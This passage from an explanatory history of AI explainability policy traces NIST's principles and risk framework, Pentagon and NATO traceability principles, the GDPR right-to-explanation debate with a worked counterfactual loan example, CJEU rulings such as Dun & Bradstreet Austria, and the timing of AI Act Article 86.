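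The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) listed DARPA's program as an effort parallel to the draft, without suggesting that one had led to the other. The evidence supports this description, since NIST used some of the program's research but there is no sign that it took the four principles from DARPA.

### NIST's risk management framework

A month after the draft came out, *Can AI Explain Itself* (2020), an article in a law firm's newsletter, predicted that NIST would include explainability in a broader framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for information about such a framework in July 2021 and published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

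"Explainable and interpretable" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which also include safety and privacy. NIST distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system reached its output, from interpretability, which concerns what the output means in context. The framework refers readers to the four principles but does not repeat them as a set of requirements.

The framework includes a weaker version of the knowledge limits principle. It asks organizations to document a system's limits and how people will oversee its output. A manual stating that the bird classifier works only on clear photographs of North American species would help meet this request, even if the classifier still labeled apples as cardinals. This is close to Hadjimichael's alternative, that people should operate a system only under the conditions it was built for.

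In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but not references to explainability. Even so, NIST's own work on explainability seems to have lost momentum. Its *AI Research* (2020) page on the subject announced plans for a guide to measuring AI systems, but NIST no longer updates the page.

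### Traceability in the Defense Department

The Defense Department adopted its own five principles for AI in February 2020, six months before NIST's draft. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability is the closest to explainability. It requires that relevant personnel "possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" of AI, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

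The wording comes almost entirely from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers that recommended the principles in October 2019. The board wanted "technical experts" to have this understanding. The department changed that to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders and operators as well as engineers. The principle is now a little closer to DARPA's concern with users, but it doesn't require a system to explain its outputs.

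A system can be traceable even if it is a black box. For example, the developers of a system that looks for tanks in drone footage might record where the training images came from, who labeled them, how the system performed in fog and snow, and which version is in use. Investigators could then examine these records after a mistake, even if the system labels a vehicle "tank" without giving a reason.

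A different system might explain each report of a tank to the operator by highlighting the gun barrel and tracks. But if the contractor kept no records and will not disclose the training data, the system is not traceable, because nobody can audit how it was built or find out whether the training data included tanks in snow. The highlighting might also be inaccurate, and the department would have difficulty checking it without access to the model.

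*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), similarly separates explanations of how an organization designed and governs a system from explanations of a particular decision. Traceability concerns the first kind. After NIST added "processes" to its explanation principle, records like those of the first tank detector could satisfy that principle too.

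DARPA is part of the Defense Department, and its program was about halfway through when the board made its recommendations. The program could plausibly have influenced them, but auditable data and design records are also ordinary engineering requirements. Hilburn, who commented on NIST's draft on behalf of a US Army software quality group, compared understanding an AI system to developing safety-critical software, for which engineers write detailed requirements and design documents. The Defense Department is used to buying such software and could have arrived at traceability without a research program on explanations.

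NATO combined the two ideas in its AI strategy of October 2021. One of the strategy's six principles, "Explainability and Traceability", calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The methods it mentions are mostly forms of review, such as verification and validation by NATO or its member countries. Despite its name, the principle is closer to the Pentagon's than to DARPA's goal of systems that explain themselves to users.

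The 2025 AI Action Plan involved DARPA more directly. It recommended that the agency lead a new program on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them resistant to attack, with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as partners. The plan argued that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and its use in defense risky. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals had described much the same problem in systems that labeled photographs.

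## The European debate over a right to explanation

Long before DARPA's program, a 1995 European data protection directive entitled people to know the logic behind certain automated decisions about them. The European Union replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Scholars spent years arguing over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, meaning a person's legal right to learn the reasons for an automated decision about them.

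### The wording of the law

Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organization must tell people when it collects data from them or gets their data from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for information themselves. If the organization makes automated decisions, all three articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to know the significance and "envisaged consequences" of those decisions for them.

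Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When an organization relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

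Explanations are not on that list, but Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but a recital can't create an obligation by itself. Lawyers could therefore argue that the binding articles implied the right, or that lawmakers had deliberately left it out of them.

Even the basic effect of Article 22 was uncertain. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the provision could be a ban on automated individual decisions or merely a right that each person has to invoke.

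### Does the right exist, and would it help?

The debate began in June 2016, when Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) that the General Data Protection Regulation would "effectively create" a right to explanation. They presented the paper at a workshop on interpretable machine learning, so some researchers in the field were discussing the law about two months before DARPA's call for proposals.

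*GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on how cloud computing systems conflict with the law, summarizes the case for the right as resting on Articles 15 and 22 together with Recital 71. The recital names the right, and the articles give people information and a chance to contest decisions, which is hard without knowing the reasons for them. Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation should at least show how a person's data relate to the prediction, such as whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely.

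Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. The European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version has it only in the recital. Wachter and her colleagues also pointed out that a bank has to give applicants the information required by Article 13 when it collects their data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so they argued that it covers the same general information.

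The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles rejected this distinction between explaining a system and explaining its individual decisions. They argued that someone who knows how a system works and what data it used can often work out why it produced a particular result. They also argued that information is "meaningful" only if the person receiving it, who usually isn't an engineer, can understand it and use it to exercise their other rights.

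The drafting history is good evidence that lawmakers chose to leave a right to explanation out of Article 22. The argument from timing is weaker because people can use Article 15 after a decision, when there is something specific to explain.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would help people much even if it existed. In 2017, they called it "probably not the remedy you are looking for". In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", the illusion of a remedy. Most people have little time or expertise to pursue their rights one decision at a time. An explanation of one loan refusal also can't show a woman whether the bank refuses women more often than similar men. Edwards and Veale wanted more attention to impact assessments and to organizations that could act on behalf of many people.

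### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt still wanted people to get useful information. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a decision to change.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60 points on this formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

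$$f = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} + 4 \times \text{years in current job}$$

An applicant earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 60 − 24 + 8 = 44, which is 16 points too low, so the bank refuses the loan. She could have made up the difference with €8,000 more income, about €5,300 less debt or four more years in the job.

To choose between these, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered applicant, $x'$, who is closest to the real one, $x$. They do this by minimizing

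$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y)^2 + \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{m_k}$$

Here $y$ is the score needed for a loan. The first term penalizes missing that score, and $\lambda$ is increased until the altered applicant's score is close enough to $y$. The second term adds up the changes, each divided by $m_k$, a measure of how much applicants typically vary on that item. This makes euros and years comparable. If the typical variation is €10,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and three years for time in the job, the three changes have sizes of 0.8, 1.33 and 1.33. The income change is the smallest, so the bank would tell the applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of €38,000.

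A bank can tell a rejected applicant what would have changed its decision without showing her the formula, even if it uses a neural network that nobody can read. This approach was attractive because the inside of a complex system is difficult to explain, companies want to protect their trade secrets, and, in the view of Wachter and colleagues, no law required such an explanation. They argued that people want explanations to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and that none of these requires knowing a system's internal logic.

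Counterfactuals are least convincing as a way to contest decisions. Suppose the bank recorded the debt wrongly and the applicant owed only €2,000. Her correct score would be 62, and she should have received the loan. The statement about her income accurately describes the bank's calculation but gives her no hint of the mistake.

### The Court's rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

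The German court handling the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would not have the information to explain it. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling left open how much an agency has to explain, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

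The Court took up that question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the score the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. The agency told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

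The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. It reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, and it used Recital 71 to support this reading of the binding text. In practice, the ruling has several consequences:

- The organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The system's complexity is no excuse.
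- Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- A national court may accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.
- An organization that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first.

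Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent CK. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court did not require all of this. Under its ruling, the explanation has to be true, but CK may have to rely on a regulator or court to verify it.

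The Court's reasoning is close to Selbst and Powles's, and it contradicts the view that Article 15 covers only general information. However, the ruling concerns decisions covered by Article 22, so it doesn't establish a right to an explanation of every decision that involves an algorithm.

CK's case also supports Edwards and Veale's doubts. An Austrian court ruled in her favor in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to get an explanation for being refused a €10 contract. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports similar doubts among researchers, including the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

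### Newer rights and proposed changes

By late 2026, EU law provided for explanations in at least three places:

| Law | Decisions covered | What people can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, as interpreted by the Court | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a human's involvement and a review | Applies since November 20, 2026 |
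| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Formally applies, but depends on postponed rules |

The two newer rights can cover decisions in which a human takes part. If a loan officer makes the final decision after consulting a score, for example, the applicant doesn't have to show that the decision was "solely" automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

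It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act before December 2, 2027. In July 2026, the EU amended the act to delay many of its rules on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has applied since August 2, 2026, the act's general starting date. But the delay covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. For credit scoring, hiring and the other uses relevant to Article 86, those rules start on December 2, 2027.

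The amended act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring system might therefore not have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, though the other two laws could still require one. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make it easier to justify automated decisions under Article 22, even where a human could have made the decision. A first draft of the member states' response appeared to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A joint committee draft in the European Parliament in June 2026 also largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data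 intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with Parliament were still to come. These proposals had therefore not yet changed the articles that the Court interpreted.

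### Is there a link to DARPA?

DARPA's program cannot have shaped the GDPR, which the EU adopted four months before the agency posted its call for proposals. There is also little evidence that the law prompted the program. DARPA's plan dates from 2015, and the agency justified it by citing the needs of analysts and operators.

The users DARPA wanted to help need different explanations from the people the GDPR protects. A loan officer who uses a scoring system needs to know when to distrust it, for example when it assesses self-employed applicants. DARPA wanted to produce this kind of understanding. A refused applicant needs to know what the bank used against her and whether she can challenge the decision. Telling her that she would have been approved with €8,000 more income might help her, but it wouldn't tell the loan officer when the system is likely to fail.

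Journalists and researchers nevertheless presented DARPA's program together with the possibility that Europe would require companies to explain automated decisions. "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", one of the articles on Gunning's 2017 slide of press coverage, discusses both, as does Cliff Kuang's "Can A.I. Be Taught to Explain Itself?", published in *The New York Times Magazine* in November 2017.

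Schwalbe and Finzel's survey pairs DARPA's program with the European right to explanation, and Rudin criticized both in her 2019 paper. She objected to DARPA's chart. She also objected that a right to explanation would not require an interpretable model, so a company could keep its black box and add a post-hoc explanation.

These writers were describing two reasons to work on the same problem. Researchers could cite both military funding and legal demand, and each may have made the other more persuasive, but mentioning them together is not evidence that one caused the other.

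The name of DARPA's program, "Explainable AI (XAI)", appears in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019. The guidelines describe XAI as a field of research and call its methods vital, but that passage does not mention DARPA. They make explainability and traceability part of a broader requirement for transparency. Six months later, the Defense Innovation Board recommended traceability to the Pentagon.

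The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment doesn't mention XAI or DARPA. The judges relied on the GDPR's wording in several languages, earlier cases, and guidelines from European data protection authorities. They didn't cite Wachter and colleagues either, although they accepted much the same kind of explanation.

The AI Act's rules for developers are closer to DARPA's concerns than Article 86 is. Developers of high-risk systems will have to document the technical measures that help organizations using these systems interpret the output. Those organizations include banks and employers, whose staff, like DARPA's analysts, have to decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. The need for human oversight is enough to explain this resemblance without any influence from DARPA.
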